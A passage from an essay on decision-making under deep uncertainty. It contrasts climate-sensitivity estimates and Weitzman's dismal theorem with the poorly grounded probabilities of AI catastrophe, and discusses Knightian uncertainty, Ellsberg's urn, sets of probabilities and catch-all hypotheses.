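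Weitzman also made a rough estimate of the climate tail. The average of 22 studies suggested a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C. Warming might also release methane and carbon dioxide from thawing soils, which would cause further warming. In the standard formula, sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks, and one study suggested adding about 0.067 to g for these releases. This small increase in g raises a sensitivity of 7°C to 11.5°C. Weitzman settled on a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

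### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, agrees in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution is important, but concludes that the theorem needs special conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. He explains in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that these conditions concern both the shape of the distribution and how strongly people dislike risk.

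Weitzman answered two of Nordhaus's objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). In the first, Nordhaus preferred to treat the 22 studies as repeated measurements of the same quantity, which would make the combined tail thinner. Weitzman replied that most of them used different models and methods, and that even a 2 per cent chance of a climate sensitivity above 6.4°C would be disturbing. Later research gives Nordhaus some support, since Sherwood's team narrowed the range by combining largely independent lines of evidence.

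Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman's formula for the value of consumption can produce extreme results. Weitzman pointed out that Nordhaus used the same formula in his own models. He argued that if the formula is unreliable for catastrophes, those models' reassuring conclusions are unreliable too.

Weitzman also criticized how economists model damage. In Nordhaus's model, warming reduces consumption by a percentage that rises with temperature, so economic growth can compensate for a lot of warming. If warming instead reduces welfare directly, extra income offsets less of the harm, and the optimal emissions cuts in the same model are much deeper, even without uncertainty.

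*Testing the dismal theorem* examines estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not show tails fat enough for the theorem to apply, and the third did so only with a heavy weight on the distant future. Previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support. However, a model's results can reflect only the uncertainty its designers put into it, so thin tails are weak evidence against a theorem about what the designers may have missed.

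Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. People accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road, so they evidently don't put unlimited value on avoiding it, and humanity can't lose more than everything it has. But the tail still matters when the loss is limited. Suppose that every outcome beyond four scale units causes the same catastrophic loss, L. The expected loss from these outcomes is 0.00003 × L under the normal distribution and 0.014 × L under the t distribution, which is over 400 times as large. Weitzman is right that analysts who choose a thin tail without good evidence have assumed away most of the danger.

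More evidence reduces the problem. With 30 degrees of freedom instead of three, the chance of exceeding four scale units falls from 0.014 to about 0.0002. Climate scientists have made progress of this kind since 2009. If there is now a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 5°C, as the IPCC's 2021 range roughly implies, Weitzman's adjustment for thawing soils gives about 7°C instead of 11.5°C. AI researchers have no comparable series of measurements of the harm advanced AI might do, so their estimates of the worst outcomes still depend mostly on their starting assumptions.

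## Is the difference in understanding only one of degree?

Climate science may simply be further along than AI research on a path that every field follows. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. Nobody fully understands any field.
2. Nobody is completely ignorant about any field either.
3. So people's understanding of every field lies somewhere between these extremes.
4. So fields differ only in degree in how well people understand them.

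If the argument is right, someone estimating the risk from AI today has the same task as Charney's panel did in 1979, though perhaps with weaker evidence.

### Neither certain nor blank

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, contrast asteroid impacts with political dangers. Astronomers can study old craters and survey the sky. If the record showed one impact every thousand years on average, with no trend, they would have good reason to put the chance of an impact next year at about 0.1 per cent. Nobody has such a record for a terrorist attack with a biological weapon in the next decade, or for a worldwide totalitarian regime, so analysts have to rely on analogies and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic still place all these risks on a "continuum of analytic tractability" rather than sorting them into "scientific" and "speculative" ones.

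One of their reasons is that researchers who studied only the risks with good data would ignore many of the largest. That is a good reason to study the other risks, but it would be just as good if risks did come in two kinds. Their example of a cave helps the argument more. Someone who doesn't know whether a lion lives in a cave may be wise to stay out, even if the cave is empty. There may be no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth this century, but astronomers have to allow for one until they have worked out every asteroid's orbit. The probability of an impact therefore reflects people's ignorance, just as the probability of an AI catastrophe does, though there is much more evidence about asteroids.

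Others do draw a sharp line. Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020), an opinion piece about a book by Toby Ord, treats Ord's work on natural risks as rigorous but says that anyone who announces a one-in-six chance that the world will soon end "has not a clue". Such a line is hard to place, because even the risk from asteroids depends partly on whether humanity would manage to deflect one, which is as speculative as most questions about AI.

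Aird (2020), in *Risk and uncertainty*, argues that there is no absolute distinction between risk, where people are usually said to know the probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where they are said not to. Aird thinks such a distinction would require some probabilities that people know with complete certainty, or some about which they know nothing at all, and doubts that either kind exists.

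The standard example of a known probability is the one-in-six chance that a fair die will show a six. But somebody may have swapped the die, its edges may have worn down, or the person throwing it may have practised. Aird would happily bet at one in six, but he wouldn't be absolutely certain that the figure is right.

A standard example of an unknown probability is the danger from a new virus. Aird replies that there have been other viruses, and asks whether the new one is more likely to kill between 0 and 1 million people or between 1 trillion and 1 trillion plus 1 million. Everyone can answer, because there are fewer than a trillion people. This shows little more than that nobody is completely ignorant, since the same person may have no idea whether the virus will kill a thousand people or a hundred million.

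Philip Tetlock has better evidence, which Aird also cites. Tetlock collected hundreds of political events that clever people had called unique, and found that the best forecasters could still give fairly accurate probabilities for them. However, those forecasts were for events at most a few years ahead, and the forecasters found out whether they had been right.

*Dealing with Technological Uncertainty* directly challenges the second step by claiming that the probabilities risk analysts need are "always unavailable" for future technologies whose basic structure is new. That is true of measured frequencies, but people can have relevant knowledge without statistics. Before the first airliner flew, nobody had accident rates for airliners, but everybody knew that people seldom survive a fall from a great height.

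The philosopher Dominic Roser explains how people can have a probability before they have statistics. Aird quotes him at length in a companion post, *Ways of describing the “trustworthiness” of probabilities*. Roser distinguishes having any probability at all from having one with good epistemic credentials. In its third assessment report, the IPCC gave a range for future temperatures without a probability that the true value would fall within it, and in its fourth it added probabilities. Roser finds it implausible that these probabilities suddenly appeared between the two reports. He thinks it more likely that scientists had hunches all along, and that the evidence for them gradually improved until it was strong enough to publish.

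The history of climate sensitivity estimates since Charney's panel fits this description well, but those were all estimates of the same quantity, which the panel had defined. AI researchers have to agree on what to measure before they can improve their estimates in this way.

### Degrees of error

If nobody fully understands anything, someone might conclude that all theories are equally wrong. A student who believed something like this wrote to Isaac Asimov. The student argued that people in every century had thought they understood the universe and had been mistaken, so modern knowledge must be wrong too.

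Asimov (1989), in *The Relativity of Wrong*, used the shape of the Earth to argue that theories can be wrong to different degrees. People who thought the Earth was flat believed that its surface curved by 0 inches per mile. On a sphere of the right size it curves by about 8 inches per mile, so they were nearly right. Newton argued that a spinning planet must bulge at the equator, and because of this bulge the curvature actually varies between 7.973 and 8.027 inches per mile. In 1958 satellite measurements showed that the bulge is slightly larger south of the equator, a correction of millionths of an inch per mile. Because each theory was less wrong than the one before, Asimov prefers to call such theories incomplete.

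This gives the degree argument a clear meaning, since a theory can be closer to or further from the truth. But a small error can become a large one when people apply the theory further from the cases it fits. The Earth's surface drops below a flat line by about 8 inches after one mile, but by about 6,700 feet after a hundred, because the drop grows with the square of the distance. A climate model that was accurate for one degree of warming, or a safety test that was accurate for today's AI systems, could mislead people in the same way.

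Asimov also limits his claim, saying that theories improve by gradual refinement "once scientists get hold of a good concept". The electrical experimenters of the 1740s had not yet agreed on one, and people who call AI safety pre-paradigmatic doubt that it has one. So AI safety may not yet have reached the stage at which the steady progress in Asimov's example begins. Scientists can also easily say how wrong the flat-earth theory was, because satellites have measured the planet, but nobody can yet say how far current ideas about AI are from the truth.

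Understanding comes in degrees, even when no single number can measure it. People either know that a bus leaves at nine or they don't, but they can understand a bus network more or less well. A passenger may know one route, a driver may know the whole timetable, and a planner may know what would happen if a bridge closed. The planner understands the network best by Elgin's definition, because the planner has more information, sees more connections and can draw more inferences.

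### Heaps, lakes and casinos

The first three steps of the argument are therefore plausible, but the fourth does not follow from them. An ancient puzzle called the paradox of the heap shows why:

1. A million grains of sand make a heap.
2. Taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap.
3. So, after enough repetitions, a single grain is a heap.

The conclusion is plainly false, although nobody can say which grain made the difference. So two things can be very different even if there is no exact point where one becomes the other. Likewise, nobody could say exactly how much evidence would make a forecast about AI as good as one about asteroids, but today's forecasts about AI are much worse.

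Defenders of the degree argument can accept this. Aird thinks it is reasonable to call some situations more like risk and others more like uncertainty, and objects only to treating the two as separate categories. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, but still reject the estimates as a basis for policy. These views are consistent because a difference of degree may be large enough to make an estimate useless for some purposes.

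A gradual change can even determine whether people can answer a question. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) describes three chemicals that each cause a disease in 0.5 per cent of the people exposed to them. If each chemical reaches 5,000 people, each causes the disease in 25 of them.

| | Cases without the chemical | Cases with it | What doctors can find out |
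|---|---|---|---|
| A rare liver cancer | Almost 0 | 25 | Who the victims are |
| Leukaemia | 50 | 75 | That the chemical does harm, but not to whom |
| Lung cancer | 500 | 525 | Probably nothing |

Chance alone would often move the number of lung cancers up or down by 20 or more, so 25 extra cases would not stand out. The harm is the same in all three groups, which differ only in how common the disease was to begin with. That is a difference of degree, yet the doctors can identify every victim in one group and may never suspect the chemical in another.

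A smooth scale can also have a sharp break partway along it. A lake's temperature changes gradually and never reaches absolute zero or the heat of the sun, but the water still turns to ice at 0°C. Aird is therefore wrong that a sharp distinction needs a case at one of the extremes. Anyone who thinks that poorly understood fields differ in kind could look for a similar threshold, such as when a field gets its first accepted theory.

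One reader of Aird's post suggested that the difference in kind is between bets that can be repeated many times and bets that can't. A casino with a 3 per cent advantage can't predict any single bet, but it can be nearly sure of making a profit over a year. A gambler who can afford only one bet can't be nearly sure of the result. Suppose a coin toss pays $60 for heads and costs $50 for tails. The chance of being behind is 50 per cent after one toss, about 18 per cent after a hundred and about 0.2 per cent after a thousand.

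Aird replies that the gambler and the casino can have the same kind of knowledge about the odds, and that the gambler should be more careful because going broke is so bad. This seems right. In any case, repetition doesn't distinguish AI from climate change, because humanity has only one climate and can't average the results over many.

### More than one scale

The third step assumes that every field can be placed on a single scale. But "good epistemic credentials" can mean several things. Roser mentions a probability that we can calculate rather than guess, a probability that is an exact number rather than a rough range, and a probability that doesn't depend on a partial theory.

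Aird's companion post also cites the philosopher Amanda Askell, who calls a probability *resilient* if one expects new evidence to change it little. A 50 per cent probability is resilient for heads on a coin that has been tossed many times, but fragile for a win in a match between two unknown tennis players. Askell also distinguishes the *weight* of the evidence, which is how much there is, from its *balance*, which is how strongly it favours one side.

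Another philosopher, Adam Elga, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. He argues that perfect rationality requires a single number for the chance that the next object is toothpaste, while some philosophers think that a reasonable person would give only a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent. Elga also gives an example in which everyone can be precise with hardly any evidence. The chance that an even number of people were born in 1984 is clearly very close to 50 per cent.

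A probability can be precise even when there is little evidence for it. Whole fields can also be strong on one scale and weak on another. Seismologists have theory and the early anaesthetists had reliable results, and it isn't obvious which group understood its subject better. One field clearly ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every scale and better on at least one. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how much weight a person gives each scale.

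This also undermines Aird's reply to another reader, who had pointed out that words can be useful even when their boundaries are vague. Aird answered that separate words are most useful for things that differ in many ways, as cars do from trucks. Risk and uncertainty, Aird thought, differ along a single dimension, so "more" and "less" well grounded would do. But Aird's list contains several ways of being well grounded. Some of them overlap, since a large amount of evidence usually makes a probability resilient too, but the 1984 example shows that a probability can be well grounded in one way and not in another. So by Aird's own standard, there may be a good reason to keep separate words.

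The objection is weaker against the comparison between climate change and AI, because climate scientists seem to do at least as well as AI researchers on every scale when judging how likely a global catastrophe is.

Having several scales does not turn a difference of degree into a difference of kind. One house may be taller and another wider, so neither is simply bigger, but their heights and widths still differ only in degree. The objection shows there may be no answer to how far AI safety is behind climate science overall.

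### Missing numbers and missing outcomes

A gap in knowledge can be a number that nobody has measured or a possibility that nobody has thought of. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* makes this distinction between people who know the threats an activity poses but can't estimate how likely they are and people who don't know what the threats are. *The Idea of Precaution* divides the knowledge behind risk decisions into four types, beginning with certainty and fully calculable risk. These are differences in kind, so anyone who argues that understanding differs only in degree has to show that they can be reduced to differences in degree.

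A wider margin of error can allow for a number that nobody has measured, but it may be far too small for a possibility that nobody has thought of. If the woman driving to the airport had added 20 minutes for anything she had forgotten, she would still have missed her flight, because the clocks had gone forward an hour.

Aird answers with an example from Nate Soares. Suppose someone puts the chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years at 50 per cent. Events that nobody has imagined will probably affect the outcome. If this person expects most of them to make a cure harder, the estimate should go down. If there is no reason to expect them to help or hinder, the estimate can stay at 50 per cent, though the person should expect it to change a great deal as these events occur.

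This answer works when the question is clear and only the causes are unknown. Human extinction is a clear enough outcome. An analyst can write

P(extinction) = P(extinction by a listed cause) + P(extinction by an unlisted cause),

where the first term counts every extinction in which a listed cause played a part. The second term is very hard to estimate, but it is a number like any other. What it can't do is tell anyone which precautions to take, since nobody can build a safeguard against a cause they have not imagined.

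Nobody can give a probability to an outcome that nobody has thought of. Aird concedes this, but attributes it to the limits of human minds, because people could estimate a probability as soon as someone described the outcome to them. That is a fair defence of the claim that any question can be given a probability, but it is less help to an analyst who has to finish a report before anyone has described the outcome.

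Every field has both unmeasured numbers and unimagined outcomes, even though these seem to be different kinds of gap. Charney's panel admitted that it might have overlooked something important, and AI researchers could measure plenty of ordinary quantities better. Climate science and AI research differ in how much of their ignorance is of each kind, which is again a difference of degree.

### The argument in reverse

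Aird argues that because there is no sharp line between risk and uncertainty, people always have probabilities, however poor. Hansson starts from a similar premise but concludes that nearly every real decision is made under uncertainty. If risk means that people know the probabilities, then strictly speaking the only clear cases are textbook dice and coins, which are fair by assumption. People who treat a real decision as a case of risk have chosen to simplify it.

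Hansson gives the example of low-dose radiation. Experts can supply exact figures for its effects, but a decision based on them is a decision under risk only for someone who is absolutely certain that the figures are right. For anyone less certain, the possibility that the experts are wrong, as they have been before, may be the largest part of the danger. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil with Indifference*, similarly takes uncertainty to be the default, and calls it a "cognitive achievement" to be able to legitimately treat something as a risk.

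By this strict standard, climate change and AI are on the same side of the line. *Alternative Types of Ambiguity and their Effects on Climate Change Regulation* reserves the word "risk" for cases in which the probabilities are "perfectly known", and finds that most sources of uncertainty about the climate don't qualify. *AI under great uncertainty* reaches a similar verdict on decisions about AI policy. Only a standard somewhere between Aird's and Hansson's could separate the two fields:

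| What it takes to have a probability | Fair die | Climate sensitivity | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any relevant evidence (Aird, Roser) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a poor one |
| Enough evidence for the purpose | Yes | For many purposes | Doubtful |
| Complete certainty about the probability (Hansson) | Only in a textbook | No | No |

The amount of evidence needed depends on what is at stake. Hansson imagines opening a revolver, checking it carefully and concluding that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks whether they may pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. He has the same evidence as before, but a mistake would now kill him. On this view, people should demand the most evidence where a catastrophe is possible, and some estimates about climate change might lack sufficient evidence too.

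The two arguments also lead to different advice. Someone persuaded by Aird will apply the methods of climate science to AI, while someone persuaded by Hansson will trust those methods less in climate science. The lack of a sharp line is no reason to prefer one argument to the other.

Hansson does suggest one important reason why a well-understood field is easier to work in. Human minds are too limited to attach a probability to everything, so people have to treat many uncertain beliefs as settled. An engineer designing a machine questions a few parts at a time and takes the rest for granted. Similarly, climate scientists can take the physics of heat radiation for granted while they argue about clouds. AI researchers have fewer settled results to rely on, so they have to question more things at once. Their estimates could improve gradually, but a wider margin of error doesn't capture this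 added difficulty.

The degree argument therefore refutes the claim that climate scientists have probabilities and AI researchers have none. It does not show that both fields need the same method, because a method may need a minimum amount of evidence to work. Cooke's weights, for example, need calibration questions that show whose judgement to trust, and the short-run questions in the 2022 tournament did not show whose judgement to trust on human extinction.

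## Are some uncertainties beyond probability?

Even if understanding comes in degrees, there could be questions we don't understand at all, for which there is no probability to estimate. People who believe such questions exist usually cite the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, though Knight in particular supports them less than they think.

### What Knight and Keynes claimed

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why competition does not wipe out profits. A champagne maker loses some bottles to bursting, but the share that bursts hardly changes, so the maker can treat the loss as a cost and charge customers for it. If businesses could treat every danger this way, competition would leave them no profit. Knight concluded that profit comes from dangers that nobody can turn into a regular cost.

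Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability. Anyone can calculate that a perfect die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six. An insurer finds the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar decisions to count, and so has to make an estimate. The manufacturer may also express confidence in that estimate as a fraction, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat this fraction as an objective probability.

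Elsewhere in the same chapter, Knight sounds more like Aird. He calls the difference between statistics and estimates "a matter of degree only", since nothing is completely unlike everything else. He even describes a way to get statistics about estimates, by checking how often the same person's judgements have been right. Cooke uses calibration questions to check experts in much the same way, and in a post for Resources for the Future, he credits Knight with anticipating the idea.

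Cooke thinks Knight's modern followers have not read Knight. Knight wrote that people could also call his risk and uncertainty "objective" and "subjective" probability, so he did see a connection between uncertainty and probability. He also wrote before the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to measure a subjective probability by the bets a person would accept. For example, someone who would pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens thinks the event has about a 20 per cent chance of happening. Ramsey's method only partly answers Knight, because it measures how strongly a person believes something, while Knight's complaint was that there may be very little evidence behind the belief.

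In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) did not count a roulette wheel as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time. "We simply do not know," he wrote. People have to act anyway, so they assume that the present will continue, trust current prices or copy everyone else. Keynes thought all three habits were liable to collapse.

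Keynes's example of war is less convincing now than in 1937, since forecasters thought a Russian invasion of Ukraine was likely shortly before it happened. But Keynes was thinking of longer periods, for which forecasters have no comparable record.

Keynes had made a more radical argument in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). As Broad (1922) explained in a review, Keynes saw no reason to think that all probabilities lie on one scale. On his view, they are like points on several roads between certain falsehood and certain truth. We can say which of two points on the same road is further along, but we can't always compare points on different roads. Suppose a walker sees a high barometer reading, which suggests dry weather, and black clouds, which suggest rain. Keynes thought there might be no answer to whether rain was more likely than not.

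Ramsey (1922) agreed that some pairs of statements, such as "my carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general", may have no probability connecting them. But he thought that a probability could also have a numerical value that nobody is clever enough to work out. If he is right, our failure to find a number doesn't show that there isn't one, though a risk analyst still can't use a number that nobody can find.

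### Every choice implies a number

Ramsey's idea about bets led some later economists to reject Knight's distinction. If a woman pays $100 to avoid a possible loss of $10,000, she is acting roughly as if the loss had at least a 1 per cent chance of happening. Milton Friedman therefore thought we may treat people as if they gave a probability to every conceivable event.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that one could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers. Nobody would conclude that the dogs know the true risk. A regulator's decision to approve an AI system likewise implies some probability of disaster, but doesn't show that the regulator had any basis for that probability.

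Sunstein asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm within fifty years. He says the probability might be 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and he does not see how anyone could choose between these figures. He also asks how likely it is that at least a hundred million people will be alive in 10,000 years, and thinks most people can say only that the answer is above 0 and below 100 per cent.

Sunstein is right that people's choices can imply a probability that is based on no evidence, but that does not make all probabilities equally good. Someone who put the chance of a hundred million people surviving for 10,000 years at one in a trillion would be claiming to know a great deal, and others could fairly ask how they knew it. A question is completely beyond probability only if no probability would be an unreasonable answer to it, and Sunstein's examples do not meet that condition.

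Sunstein concedes that "pure" Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation, where officials can usually say something like "above 1 but below 5 per cent". He calls this *bounded uncertainty*, in which people know that a probability lies between two limits but nothing about where, and he places it on a continuum with pure uncertainty. He insists that the rare cases of pure uncertainty still matter, because we are living with some of them.

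In *Presbyter takes Knight*, Powers (2010) goes further in the other direction. He models an insurer facing a major, unprecedented change in how liability claims are settled, and finds that it can still forecast and make decisions using ordinary Bayesian methods. These methods fail only if it is mathematically impossible to assign probabilities consistently to the set of possible outcomes, which Powers regards as a highly abstract case.

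### Ellsberg's urn

Knight considered a man who knows that an urn contains red and black balls but not how many of each. Knight thought that the man, if forced to bet, would have to act as if the two colours were equally likely. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg used a similar urn to argue that reasonable people don't always bet that way.

Ellsberg's urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and can win $100.

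| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B, and also D to C. In each case they choose the bet whose chance they know. Suppose such a person has a single probability for each colour, written r, b and y, and wants the best chance of winning. Preferring A to B means that

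r > b.

Preferring D to C means that

b + y > r + y,

and subtracting y from both sides gives b > r. Both can't be true, so no single set of probabilities fits the two choices. Disliking risk can't explain them either, because the prize is always $100. A fixed suspicion that the organiser put in very few black balls would explain the first choice, but it would make C better than D.

One reply is that the choices are simply a mistake. The economist Howard Raiffa defended it with a coin toss, and his argument also works for this urn. The player bets on black if the coin shows heads and on yellow if it shows tails. If there are k black balls, the chance of winning is

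½ × k/90 + ½ × (60 − k)/90 = 1/3,

whatever k is. This is exactly the chance of winning by betting on red. So a person who thinks that black and yellow are both worse bets than red can toss a coin between the two worse bets and get one that is just as good.

This shows that the player can avoid the unknown proportion without giving anything up, but only if offered a choice of colours. A government approving a new technology usually can't toss a coin to cancel out its ignorance. Ellsberg also reported that some people kept to their choices on reflection, which is some evidence that they weren't just confused. But as Sunstein says of similar research, people's intuitions may be weak evidence of what is rational.

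### Using a set of probabilities

A middle way between giving one number and giving none is to hold a *set of probabilities*, which contains every assignment the evidence allows. For Ellsberg's urn the set has 61 members, one for each possible number of black balls from 0 to 60. Red has a probability of 1/3 in all of them, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A player who judges each bet by its worst chance will prefer A to B (1/3 against 0) and D to C (2/3 against 1/3), choices that no single probability could explain. Judging by the worst chance is only one of several possible rules for choosing with a set.

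Researchers have tried other replacements for probability, and some give absurd results. Cooke recalls an early rule of "fuzzy" logic that sets the uncertainty of two statements together equal to the lower of their separate values. By this rule, if it is half certain that Quincy is a man and half certain that Quincy is a woman, it is also half certain that Quincy is both. A set of probabilities avoids this because each probability in the set follows the ordinary rules, so the probability of "both" is always zero.

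One problem with sets of probabilities is that evidence can widen the range or leave it unchanged. Suppose a person's range for some disaster runs from 1 to 50 per cent, and they then find evidence that is ten times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the lower end rises to about 9 per cent and the upper end to about 91 per cent. The range has widened from 49 points to 82, even though the person has learned something. More evidence of the same strength would eventually narrow it. But if the range starts at exactly 0 to 100 per cent, no such evidence will ever narrow it, because Bayes' rule leaves both ends where they are.

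The limits of a probability range are also hard to justify. An official who says only that a risk is between 1 and 5 per cent still claims to know that it isn't 6 per cent, and may have no better evidence for that limit than for a single number within the range.

Sets of probabilities give less support than they seem to for the argument that some uncertainties differ in kind from others. A single probability is a set with one member, and a range can be any width, so sets lie on the same continuum as Sunstein's bounded uncertainty. But they let an analyst report ignorance that a single number would not show.

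### Outcomes that nobody has conceived

Ellsberg's player knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow. Any method based on probability needs such a list, because the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 100 per cent. The best argument that some uncertainties differ in kind from others is that a single probability and a set of probabilities both fail if the true outcome is not on the list.

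In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Ngo (2023) imagines someone two hundred years ago asking whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. Even if this person listed every science they knew and every future one they could imagine, they would almost certainly leave out computer science.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists choose the best theory they have thought of, but have repeatedly failed to conceive of others that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. One of his examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin did not seriously consider that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. If today's scientists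 are no better at imagining alternatives, they may be wrong to trust a theory just because it beats its known rivals.

Stanford's argument is stronger for theories than for predictions. Newton did not conceive of Einstein's theory, but his own theory still predicts the paths of most asteroids well enough. Unconceived theories matter more when people apply an old theory to new conditions, or when a field's theories have made few successful predictions.

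The usual reply is to add a *catch-all* to the list that covers everything else. An analyst might give two theories 45 per cent each and "something else" 10 per cent. The list is now complete by definition, and the two known theories no longer share all the probability.

Analysts can sometimes estimate how large the catch-all should be. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing:

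chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases.

People can sometimes estimate the probability of an event they have not imagined. If a biologist catches 200 butterflies and 10 species appear only once, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught. The biologist can estimate this without describing the new species. But the method assumes that the butterflies keep coming from the same population, and AI systems change so quickly that the next incident may not come from the same population as the last.

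Where there is nothing to count, Ngo suggests judging from the type of evidence, such as how long people have thought about the subject and how many of their predictions have come true. He would express the result as "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". Ngo says people often add the Knightian share to whichever side does not have the burden of proof, which he admits is unprincipled. With invented figures of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe would be 60 per cent if those who predict it have to prove their case, and 80 per cent if those who deny it do.

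A catch-all also makes it hard to learn from evidence. To use Bayes' rule, researchers need to know how probable each theory made what they observed, and "something else" doesn't give it a definite probability. Suppose they observe something to which the first theory gave a 2 per cent chance and the second 1 per cent. If "something else" also gave it 1 per cent, the first theory's probability rises from 45 to 62 per cent. If "something else" gave it 50 per cent, the first theory falls to 14 per cent and "something else" rises to 79. The first theory is twice as likely as the second in both cases, so the researchers can still compare the theories they know, but they can't say how likely either is to be true.

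Even that comparison may change when someone discovers what the catch-all contained. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), a work by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson on reasoning with unknown possibilities, gives an example. A man's partner says she is working late, but he then sees her enter his best friend's house. He decides that the two are probably having an affair rather than just being good friends. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had not considered. Besides adding this possibility, he now thinks friendship is more likely, relative to an affair, than he did before. If he had only moved some probability from "something else" to the party, the relative likelihood of friendship and an affair would have stayed the same.

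Expected losses are similarly difficult to estimate, because nobody knows how much damage "something else" would do. If the list gives "something else" a 10 per cent chance, that could mean a 10 per cent chance of a mild surprise or of extinction.

A catch-all therefore keeps the probabilities adding up to 100 per cent, but makes them much less useful. This is the nearest thing to a real difference in kind, although climate scientists also need a large catch-all when they estimate the harm from 4°C of warming.

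### Climate models with the wrong form

In *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, Smith and Stern (2011) apply Knight's distinction to climate science. They call uncertainty *imprecision* when scientists can give a reliable probability, and *ambiguity* when they can't. A coffee cup dropped from a great height onto a hard floor will shatter, though nobody can say into how many pieces. Similarly, they think scientists can be sure that 6°C of warming would do extreme harm, even if they can't describe the details or give them probabilities.

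Smith and Stern criticise treating a group of climate models as a sample. If 30 of 40 models predict drier summers somewhere, the probability is not therefore 75 per cent, because the models share simplifications and nobody drew them at random from all possible models. A model may also be reliable only under certain conditions. Smith and Stern suggest that modellers report what fraction of their simulations have moved outside those conditions, and how this fraction grows as the simulations run further into the future.

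They leave open whether such questions have probabilities and ask instead whether a probability is "decision-relevant", meaning robust enough to act on. They argue that an expert who has a hunch may sensibly refuse to bet on it, and that no one can use Bayes' theorem to check whether the probabilities that go into it are any good. They also suggest asking an easier question, since a scientist who can't give the probability of some outcome may still be able to say whether it is below half a per cent.

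Cooke objects to this whole approach and names Stern as a leading member of a "bandwagon" of economists who say that probability doesn't apply to much of climate change. He notes that AI researchers spent years exploring alternatives to probability, then mostly abandoned them. "Bayes" rose from 26 per cent of the mentions of rival approaches in papers at the subject's main conference in 1985 to 97 per cent in 2012. This shift shows what researchers found useful, but not that their probabilities were reliable in fields with little data. Cooke's better argument is that experts can state probabilities and then be tested, as the ice-sheet researchers were. Smith and Stern could accept this method wherever the test resembles the real question.

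In 2014 Smith, the philosopher Roman Frigg and two colleagues gave a mathematical reason for distrusting some model-based probabilities. They imagined a pond in which x is the number of fish, as a fraction of the most it can hold. A forecaster's model says that x becomes 4x(1 − x) at each step. In one version of the example, the real population follows a slightly different formula,

3.92y + 0.32y², where y = x(1 − x).

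From the same starting point, the model and the real population never differ by more than 0.005 after one step, but each further step can magnify the difference. If both start at 0.2, the model gives 0.82 after four steps and the real population is 0.79. After eight steps, the model gives 0.40 and the real population is 0.93.

A careful forecaster would allow for uncertainty about the starting point by running the model from many possible values. If the starting point is known to within 0.0001, these runs give results within about 0.03 of 0.40 after eight steps. The forecaster would give almost no chance to the value that actually occurs, and measuring the starting point more accurately would only narrow the forecast around the wrong value. Frigg and colleagues had in mind the official British climate projections of 2009, which gave probabilities for local conditions in 25-kilometre squares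 until late this century.

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin objected that a general argument of this kind can't show which climate projections are unreliable. A projection's reliability depends on what the model is used for. Over thousands of steps, the two fish formulas give about the same distribution of values, so the wrong one would still predict the long-run average well. Climate scientists also mostly want averages, and the good record of old global temperature projections suggests that errors in the form of the models' equations have not ruined those. The objection is less reassuring about projections for a particular 25-kilometre square.

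The fish example therefore supports a limit on some probabilities rather than on climate science as a whole, and it applies only to models in which small differences grow quickly. Small differences do not grow this way in the event trees that analysts draw for AI, which are more likely to fail because a branch is missing.

### Talking past each other about AI

People who disagree about Knightian uncertainty often don't realise it. Ngo describes two sets of norms for stating how likely something is. People following *inside-view norms* report the probability implied by their own model of the world, while those following *Knightian norms* first adjust it for possible gaps in that model. For example, someone following Knightian norms who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still put the chance at 10 or 20 per cent, because the subject is so poorly understood.

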